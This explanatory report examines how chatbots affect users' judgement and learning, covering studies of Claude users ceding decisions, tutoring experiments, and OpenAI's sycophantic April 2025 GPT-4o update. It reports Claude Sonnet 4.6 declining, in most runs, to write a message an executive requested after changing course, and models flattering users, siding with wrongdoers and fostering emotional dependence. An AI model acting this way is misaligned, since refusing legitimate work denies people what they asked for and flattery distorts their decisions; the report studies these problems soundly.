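Users rated conversations below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. This is unsurprising, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation will rate it badly. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation above average, since from their point of view Claude had helped them see the truth.

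This is a problem for any company that trains on ratings. Developers commonly train a preference model to predict which of several replies people will like, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If people like being told that their ex is a narcissist, the preference model will learn to reward replies that say so, and the chatbot will learn to give them. OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known example of how training on user approval can affect a chatbot.

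Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models had this fault. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over someone's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and checked which answers the preference model scored highest. Choosing the top-scoring answers made little difference to how often Claude took over. Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would predict. But the model didn't correct the problem, so a developer that wants a chatbot to leave decisions with people has to train for that separately.

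Asking people for a rating a week after they sent the message would catch much of the regret, and Sharma and colleagues recommend training on longer-term outcomes. But later ratings would miss people who still believe that the neighbours are spies.

### Compared with what?

The study didn't compare Claude with human advisers, or with what the same people would have done alone, so its rates don't show whether Claude makes people's decisions worse. Friends also take sides in a breakup and dictate text messages, and they have their own grudges. A user whose only other adviser was an angry best friend may have decided better with Claude. Unlike a friend, a chatbot is available at any hour for any number of questions and gives similar advice to millions of people at once, but neither difference establishes that people decide worse with it.

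The sample also covers only one product in one week, shortly before Christmas, when people may talk about family more than usual. Other companies' chatbots behave differently and attract different users. The researchers could look only at single conversations, so if someone asks Claude to make twenty small decisions a day, each in a separate chat, none of those chats would raise concern. People who regret a message may also never go back to tell Claude about it. The figures for actual harm are therefore probably too low, while the figures for potential harm include many conversations that did no harm.

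### Models differ in how readily they decide

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their own future. For each behaviour, they had one AI model write 500 requests from imaginary users and another mark the replies.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average | Differences between models |
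|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24% | Four of the newest scored 62–81%; twelve older ones, under 10% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual preference | 42% | Meta 56%, Anthropic 25% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out an error unprompted | 40% | xAI highest, at 51% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39% | Anthropic 60%, xAI 18% |
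| Encourage learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 34% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62%, GPT-5 43% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become a partner or personal adviser | 33% | Claude 3.5 models about 90%, Claude 4 models 12–24% |

The fourth row is closest to what Sharma and colleagues studied. In these tests, a user asks the model to make a major decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. The user also gives a reason for not deciding alone, such as stress, because the models always declined in early trials that didn't include a reason. Google's models averaged 43%, Meta's 30% and OpenAI's 26%. The models typically expressed reservations and then recommended something anyway.

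Models from the same company could differ just as much. OpenAI's o3 scored 49% on this behaviour and its GPT-4.1 scored 4%. Anthropic's models went from the best on social boundaries to some of the worst within about a year, even as they became more capable. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that better models don't automatically support human agency. The Claude 3.5 scores are also good evidence that developers can produce the behaviour.

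The benchmark is less useful as a ranking, and Sturgeon and colleagues discourage using it as one. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. In that test, a user might care more about palindromes than about money, and Claude tended to steer them back towards the money, which some people would consider good advice. Each test is also a single message, whereas the worst cases in the Claude data developed over dozens of exchanges. The scores describe models from 2025, which the developers have since replaced.

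### Making people think first

Wang, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) and found that the interface matters as well as the model. A chatbot could, for example, ask for the user's view before giving its verdict.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI advised them but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

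When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with designs that made them think first. Those designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but that was still far below the 49% that people with no AI got right on the same questions.

Across all the questions, people answered 56% and 57% correctly with the two kinds of AI help, compared with 42% when working alone. Since the new designs helped when the AI was wrong, they must have led people to miss a few more questions when it was right. A developer whose AI is right 99% of the time might lose more than it gains from such a design, unless the other 1% includes the decisions that people can't undo.

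Users' preferences, like their thumbs-up ratings, can be a poor guide to what helps them. Participants rated the designs that made them think as more complex. They also trusted and liked those designs slightly less, though the differences in trust and liking were too small to rule out chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

The benefit was also uneven. People who enjoy effortful thinking made fully correct decisions more often when the AI was wrong. Those who don't showed no clear gain on that measure, though both groups got better at spotting the ingredient.

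Newer evidence is mixed. In a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence (n = 373), three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and they did particularly badly with people who dislike effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot design, cites this study and reports no known test of these designs against manipulation in longer conversations, where the users in the Claude study got into trouble.

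Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, came closer to everyday chatbot use. They had 24 people write short texts with an ordinary chatbot and with six that were deliberately harder to use. One required a prompt of at least 20 words. Another asked users to draft their own answer before it replied, and a third replied only with questions. A fourth blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard, which left no hand free to copy the text.

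All six took more time and effort than the ordinary chatbot and made people feel that the writing was more their own, but only some helped people remember it. The study was small, but the pattern is plausible. Chen and Gero found that friction helped when the effort went into the task, and got in the way when it went into working around the interface, such as holding down four keys. For the user who wants a text to send to an ex, the most promising of the six is probably the one where the user writes a rough draft first, because it makes them work out what they want to say, though nobody has tested it on that kind of message.

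### The objection that friction is paternalistic

Many adults who ask a chatbot for a breakup message just want the message. They may be writing in their third language or have thought about the breakup for a year. A chatbot that makes them write a draft first treats them like pupils because of other people's mistakes.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts much of this. Its test, as the first section described, is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Askell and Carlsmith want it to provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion. But they tell Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and list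 lecturing, condescension and needless check-ins among its possible faults.

The test is clear for the regretted messages, because their senders reflected and did not endorse what they had done. But they reflected only after sending them, and Claude has to guess beforehand what they will think. The test works less well for false beliefs, because a person convinced of a conspiracy will endorse the conversation that convinced them. Anthropic published the constitution a month after the sample week, so the study can't show how well Claude follows it.

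*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. In its experiment, 360 people used an AI assistant to write a letter urging others to back a startup. They later decided to withdraw their own money and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. When the assistant simply wrote the letter, 88% sent it. When the assistant first asked whether they wanted to hear its opinion, only 61% sent the letter, about the same as when it openly objected. So even a polite question can stop some people from acting on a decision they have just made.

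It is less clear whether that harmed them. Of the 60 people whose assistant simply obeyed, 53 sent the cancellation, but 26 said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. So at least 19 people had sent a letter they disagreed with by the end. A pause might have helped them. The startup was fictional and the assistant's lines were scripted, so people with real money at stake might be either more or less hesitant.

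A third version of the assistant asked no questions and wrote a letter suspending the investment, without pointing this out. Three-quarters of the people given this version sent the letter. They felt no more pressure than the people whose assistant did what they asked, and 11 of the 45 senders still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Changing the letter this way is far more paternalistic than asking a question, and much harder to notice.

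Existing models can overstep too, and a company that trains its chatbot to protect people's judgement can end up with one that argues with their decisions. Yang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 discuss a dismissed employee with a simulated executive over several turns. The executive then changed course and asked for a message carrying out the new decision. Claude wrote it in only 4 of 45 runs, and usually asked for an explanation instead. Without the earlier conversation, it wrote the message every time.

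How much friction is justified depends partly on how many people it would bother. Anthropic's chart shows signs of actual harm in about 0.57% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, so a pause in every such conversation would interrupt about 175 conversations for each one that shows signs of harm. If the pause appeared only in conversations the classifier rated as having moderate or severe potential for harm, the number would fall to about 17. Anthropic would have to run the classifier during conversations, and users would have to accept that it was rating what they said about their relationships.

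## The same model as answer-giver and as tutor

Slowing people down is easier to justify when they are trying to learn. A student practising for a maths exam gains little from being given the answer to a practice problem, because the exam will have different problems. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how a chatbot that just gives answers affects such students, and whether giving the same chatbot different instructions changes the result.

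### The Turkish school experiment

The experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's maths (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). In each session, the teacher explained a topic and worked through examples on the board. The students then did practice problems and took an exam on very similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

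The three groups differed only in the help they had during practice. One had textbooks and class notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and had only a brief instruction to act as a maths tutor. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and chat window but had longer instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints one step at a time instead of full answers. Those instructions also included the correct solutions.

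During practice sessions, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the students without AI.

How students used each version may explain this. In the chat logs, most students with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it down, even though it was right only 51% of the time. Students with GPT Tutor more often asked for help with a step or tried an answer of their own.

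Both groups used GPT-4, so the model's abilities cannot explain why only one group fell behind. A developer could have released either version on the same day. GPT Tutor's instructions made it withhold answers and also made its hints more accurate. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes, so some of the harm from GPT Base may have come from students practising its mistakes.

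GPT Tutor also taught students no more than their textbooks did. Its large advantage during practice had disappeared by the end of the session, so a developer that judged the product by how well students did while using it would have badly misjudged both versions. Students who used GPT Base wrongly thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they had.

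### What newer models changed

GPT-4 is an old model by now, and current ones make far fewer mistakes in school maths. Better models should fix the problem if students learned less because the answers they copied were wrong, but could make it worse if the copying itself was the cause.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on this, because the researchers gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance. In the first experiment, 354 adults recruited online were paid to work on fifteen fraction problems. Some had access to GPT-5 for the first twelve and could type "answer?" to get a solution. They then lost access without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked without AI throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

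Much of that gap may be an artefact of who was excluded. Liu and colleagues left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because GPT-5 could solve the problems for anyone who was bad at fractions. In a second experiment with 667 people, they excluded people based on a short test taken without AI, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance.

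So the harm remained even when the answers were correct, but the better of the two experiments found a fairly small one, after a session of about 15 minutes. Participants also faced no penalty for doing badly, whereas a student with an upcoming exam might try harder to understand the solutions or be in more of a hurry to finish.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. This resembles the GPT Tutor result, but here people chose how to use the chatbot. Those who had access to AI but said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the group without AI. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated, even though the groups had similar scores on the first test.

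*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant difference in learning effects between ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4. Both models are old, but the result gives some reason to doubt that capability alone decides whether students learn.

Well-designed AI tutors can improve learning as well as avoid harm. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a trial in which an AI tutor that researchers designed for a university physics course outperformed active learning in class. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. One AI tutor matched an expert human at roughly 1/900 of the cost per percentage point gained.

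The form of the help seems to matter within a single product as well. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) examines a tutoring system that 148 students used in a discrete mathematics course. The system combined a chatbot with a tool that reviewed the student's own proof. Students who got access earlier did better on homework but no better on exams. Students who used the chatbot more tended to score lower on exams, but those who used the proof reviewer more did not. Less confident students used both tools more, so the chatbot may have attracted students who were already struggling in ways the analysis did not capture.

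### Programmers learning a new library

Anthropic's main study of this question is about professional skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Anthropic describes the programmers as mostly junior, though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

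Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half had an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin give a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is slightly smaller, at about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining bugs. During the tasks, programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors and had to work out what was wrong each time, while those with AI had run into a median of one.

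The AI group learned less and finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six patterns of use:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
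| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

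The top three groups learned about as much as people without AI, or more, even though the assistant would have done the whole job for them. That puts some of the responsibility on users. But the groups were tiny, and nobody assigned people to them. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were also the slowest, so they may have found Trio harder than the others did.

The study has other limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and the participants had no job that required them to know Trio. They were told to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to hand the work to the AI. But employers with tight deadlines give much the same instruction.

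Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more damage than a chat assistant, because agents need even less from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a result consistent with this, finding that coding agents raised productivity but harmed understanding.

### Study mode and learning mode

OpenAI launched study mode in July 2025. It works essentially like GPT Tutor, through instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other specialists. ChatGPT asks what the student already knows, guides them step by step and checks whether they have understood. In Anthropic's learning mode, Claude asks questions in a similar way. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* describes a "Learning" style in Claude Code, which makes the agent stop now and then and leave five to ten lines for the user to write.

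ChatGPT's study mode and Claude's Learning style are both optional. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* tells users to select the mode from a menu, and they can leave it by deleting an icon. The University of Pittsburgh's guide to Claude for Education, Anthropic's plan for universities, tells users to choose Learning from a list of styles where "Normal" is the default. So even students whose university bought Claude for teaching start with the version that gives them answers.

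Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can schedule "Study hours", when new conversations begin in study mode. Some universities can require study mode for ordinary chats, though not for Projects or custom versions of ChatGPT. According to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*, study mode is off by default even in ChatGPT for Teens, the version OpenAI released in August 2026 for users it believes to be under 18. That version also reminds teenagers about study mode when they seem to be getting ChatGPT to do their homework, but they can ignore the reminder.

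It is unclear how many people use these modes. Neither OpenAI's guide nor its report on a trial of study mode gives figures. The closest evidence is a survey cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*. Of the science and engineering students surveyed, 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. The survey covers any use of AI, not just these modes, and students may be reluctant to admit to shortcuts.

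An optional mode mostly reaches people who already want to work through the problem. The Turkish students with GPT Base didn't know they were learning less, so they would have had little reason to switch. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings.

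Making study mode the default for everyone would be a poor solution. Someone converting a recipe to metric while cooking doesn't want to be asked what they already know about ounces, and the developer often can't tell that person from a student with homework. Study mode is a better default for a 15-year-old's account on a school night, when the developer has already guessed the user's age and a wrong guess about their purpose does little harm. OpenAI built the schedule for this but left it to parents to turn on.

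Even users who choose a tutor may not get one consistently. OpenAI warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer. Pisan (2026) argues in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* that a prompt alone won't reliably keep a capable model from giving the answer when a frustrated student presses for it. Pisan's programming tutor adds a separate program that limits how much help each reply gives, a filter that removes solution code and a second model that checks risky replies. The tutor met all its targets, but it was tested only with simulated students. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its main models, which might make it more dependable.

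Evidence from 2026 on whether study mode helps is mixed. In March, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reported early results from a randomised trial with over 300 college students preparing for two exams. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students without AI. The trial found no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

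The comparison group used Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. The trial can therefore indicate whether study mode beats studying without AI, but not whether it beats ordinary ChatGPT, which most students would otherwise use. The Turkish experiment remains more useful on that question, despite the old model. OpenAI also ran the trial on its own product, and argues in the same report that test scores miss much of how AI affects learning over time. It has helped develop a broader set of measures, which researchers are testing with nearly 20,000 Estonian students. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* questions whether a company should be trusted to invent a new measure for its own product. The warning is fair, but researchers do need to follow the same students for months, which the existing trials did not do.

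Anthropic's programming study supports learning mode only indirectly. Shen and Tamkin mention learning mode as one way to keep people engaged, but their experiment used an ordinary assistant.

### Do lower scores mean dependence?

None of these experiments measured dependence. The Turkish students failed to learn a new skill in a few lessons, rather than losing one they already had, and most could presumably learn it later from a textbook. Dependence would take months or years of missed practice, and schools or employers that no longer provide an alternative. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that they do under some conditions, but cautions that an immediate test, a delayed test and a test on unfamiliar material support different claims.

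A low score without AI may also not matter much if people will always have AI. The students took the exam without a tool they would normally have, and with that tool they had done better than classmates who had only their books. A programmer who doesn't know Trio can ask an assistant about it again next month and spend the time saved on something more useful.

People may also be acquiring other skills, which a quiz on a library's details would not measure. In interviews and observed sessions with programmers, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that working fluently with AI was a separate skill that seniority did not reliably predict. One participant's company already judged job candidates partly on the quality of their prompts. Some programmers could also understand code they had not written, because the AI had followed conventions they knew.

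This argument depends on the tool being good enough to use without much checking. In the Turkish classrooms it wasn't, and students copied its errors. The programmers in Anthropic's study also saved hardly any time to spend on something else. Current models would make fewer errors and save more time, so the argument from availability is stronger in 2026 than it was during either experiment.

Answer-giving AI is weakest where someone has to take responsibility for the result. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) had novices build a working web application with AI. The researchers then removed two safeguards from the code, including the part that undoes a change when something fails. The application still looked fine under ideal conditions. Novices who had used AI without restrictions were not prepared to diagnose the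 problem. They searched the buttons and other visible parts for the fault because they had never looked at how the program handled its data.

Bastani and colleagues compare this to flying. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, they note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly when it failed. But pilots learned to fly before they relied on autopilot. A junior programmer who starts out with an agent may never learn the skill, which is a different problem from overseers losing theirs through lack of practice.

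How much this matters depends on how much checking people will still have to do. If a second AI model can find the missing safeguard, the novice doesn't need to. Anthropic's automatic check already caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Automatic checks help less when someone has to judge whether the program does what the customer wanted, or when both models tend to miss the same errors. The person responsible for a hospital's booking system still needs to know enough to recognise a bad explanation.

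Giving up sooner would be a more general loss than forgetting a library, since no tool can supply the patience to keep working on a problem the tool has failed to solve. But the evidence for it is weaker. Liu and colleagues found a clear increase in skipping in their first experiment, which had lopsided exclusions, but in the second they found one only among people who had mainly asked for answers.

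Developers can build something between an assistant that does the work and one that makes everyone practise. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* suggests that coding tools should mark which parts of a change follow the project's conventions and which are new, so that people can focus on the parts they cannot take for granted. A programmer in a hurry would still get finished code, along with a short list of parts to read before approving it.

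## ChatGPT and GPT-4o: tuning a chatbot to bring people back

OpenAI decides how agreeable ChatGPT is. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model most people got by default, and the new version praised users so extravagantly that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and tested the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

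### The April 2025 update

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer many prompts and scores the answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely, so the weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the chatbot responds.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model incorporated memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

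Engineers made many versions of the update and picked the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving small groups of users different versions and comparing how they responded. Staff called the winning version HH.

Experienced OpenAI staff also talk to each new model before launch, a step the company calls a "vibe check". One member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off. OpenAI released it anyway and finished the rollout on 25 April.

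| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A new signal from user ratings, combined with other changes | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked |
| User tests | The users who tried it seemed to like it | They also came back daily more often (four employees) |
| Staff warnings | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off | It flattered too much and was too eager to keep talking; the team opened a chat channel about sycophancy (three employees) |
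| Reason for release | Positive signals from users | Performance metrics won out over the team's judgement |

The claim about daily visits comes only from the four employees. OpenAI says it looks at "usage patterns" in its A/B tests but doesn't say how HH did on them. Neither OpenAI nor the employees say that the company trained the model on return visits. User ratings shaped the training, and if the employees are right, return visits helped OpenAI decide which version to release.

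The accounts also differ on how specific the warnings were. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, whereas the employees describe a channel devoted to it. Both could be true if the channel was separate from the formal review. But a team that had already named the problem gave management a much clearer warning than a vague feeling about tone would have.

OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI could also have delayed the release, because the previous version was still running.

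Users began complaining as soon as everyone had HH. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

That earlier version, called GG internally, dated from late March, and OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses". Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI withdrew the most absurd version after public ridicule, but hundreds of millions of people were still offered a milder one.

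The few days of HH look like a small part of the problem, and the milder version may have mattered more. Altman and other leaders had been getting strange emails since March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine ended up in hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

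### How approval turns into flattery

Nobody at OpenAI needs to have wanted a flatterer. Suppose that a user asks whether to put their savings into the cereal café, and the model drafts two replies. One praises the idea and the other asks who would pay for soggy cereal. OpenAI's main signal prefers the second reply, while users prefer the first. With invented scores between 0 and 1:

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
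|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks who would pay | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Praises the idea | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The total is a weighted average, so when approval has a weight of 20%, the sceptical reply gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66 and wins. At 40% the flattering reply wins, and the switch happens when the weight reaches one third. An engineer who raises the weight from 30% to 35%, because user feedback seems worth listening to, changes which reply the training rewards. After thousands of such comparisons, the model will also flatter people about subjects unrelated to cafés.

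User ratings are still worth collecting because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the high ratings users gave to potentially harmful Claude conversations suggest that a thumbs-up is less informative for personal advice.

Return visits can have a similar effect later in the process, when the company chooses between finished versions. People will come back to a chatbot that fixes their spreadsheets, and some will come back to one that flatters them. The return rate counts both kinds of visit the same, so a company that picks the version with the highest rate will sometimes choose the more flattering version over the better assistant. If the company builds each update on the last, small increases in flattery can add up. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before it withdrew HH.

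People outside OpenAI don't know how much of HH's appeal came from flattery, and OpenAI may not know either. Its engineers had also been trying to make HH better at science, coding and intuition, which would give people good reasons to come back.

It is also odd that test users liked HH and the public hated it. Perhaps flattery is pleasant in a single answer but becomes tiresome over a weekend of use. Or perhaps people who complain online are unusual, and most users were happy with HH. In that case, OpenAI might never have seen a problem in the usage figures and would have depended on vocal critics and its own staff to notice it.

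People at OpenAI knew about the general danger long before this. In 2020, employees argued over whether Replika, an app for creating AI friends, should be allowed to use the company's technology. Some said adults should be free to do what they wanted. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her remark is about engagement in general, so it isn't evidence that anyone predicted what HH would do.

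### Testing whether flattery brings people back

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly tested the link between flattery and return visits. They first found that 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The GPT-4o version tested dates from November 2024, months before HH, so the April update exaggerated a fault already common across the industry.

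The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third and most realistic, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as one in which they had excluded someone, and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two chatbots running on GPT-4o. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

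After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others. They were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They were also 13% more inclined to use the same chatbot again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They trusted it more and thought its answers were better. The effects on judgement were larger in the experiments with imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

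This is good evidence that people prefer a chatbot that backs them to one that condemns them, but weaker evidence about the choice developers face, since they have other options. The researchers had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Part of the 13% could reflect people avoiding a chatbot that had scolded them for eight rounds. A model that took the user's feelings seriously and then asked about the other person might lose far fewer users.

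The experiment also measured people's stated intentions after a single conversation, and wanting to return shows reliance at most. Despite the paper's title, no participant would have found it hard to give up the chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues also tested two remedies, and neither worked. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much as one they thought a person had written. A cooler, more machine-like tone didn't reduce the effect on people's judgement either. The second result is fairly encouraging for developers, because if tone makes so little difference, a chatbot can probably stay friendly while it disagrees.

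### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users protested that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Within days Altman announced that paying customers could keep GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

OpenAI set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly by late 2025, the number would be about 800,000. The percentage also includes everyone on the free plan, who couldn't select GPT-4o,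 so the share among people who could must have been higher.

Some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's service for programmers, which still offered GPT-4o. Others sent thousands of messages about the model to a podcast's live chat during Altman's appearance. One user wrote that any model can say "I love you", but "only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

Not all of this is dependence. People also complain when companies discontinue ordinary products such as shampoo, and some may have preferred GPT-4o for its writing style. But giving it up was hard for those who had come to rely on it emotionally. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend, because they were losing a support system. She also thought a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts, so the retirement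 may have taken away something useful to them.

The protest was unusual because users had many substitutes. OpenAI's newer models came with a "friendly" setting and controls for warmth, and competitors offered other chatbots. A firm that depends on AI for bookkeeping can switch suppliers with some effort, but the most attached users wanted one particular model that only OpenAI could supply. They had no say over how OpenAI would change that model or whether it would keep it available.

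This left OpenAI with no harmless option. It could keep offering a model it had itself criticised, or remove the model and hurt the people most attached to it. When it restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, some people were paying to keep an attachment. Neither account contains any sign that OpenAI planned this, and the company eventually gave up the subscriptions of anyone who stayed only for GPT-4o. Acting would have been easier before the attachments formed.

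### The trial with 981 people

OpenAI had already begun studying users' attachment to ChatGPT. In 2024 it developed a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT, and outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025).

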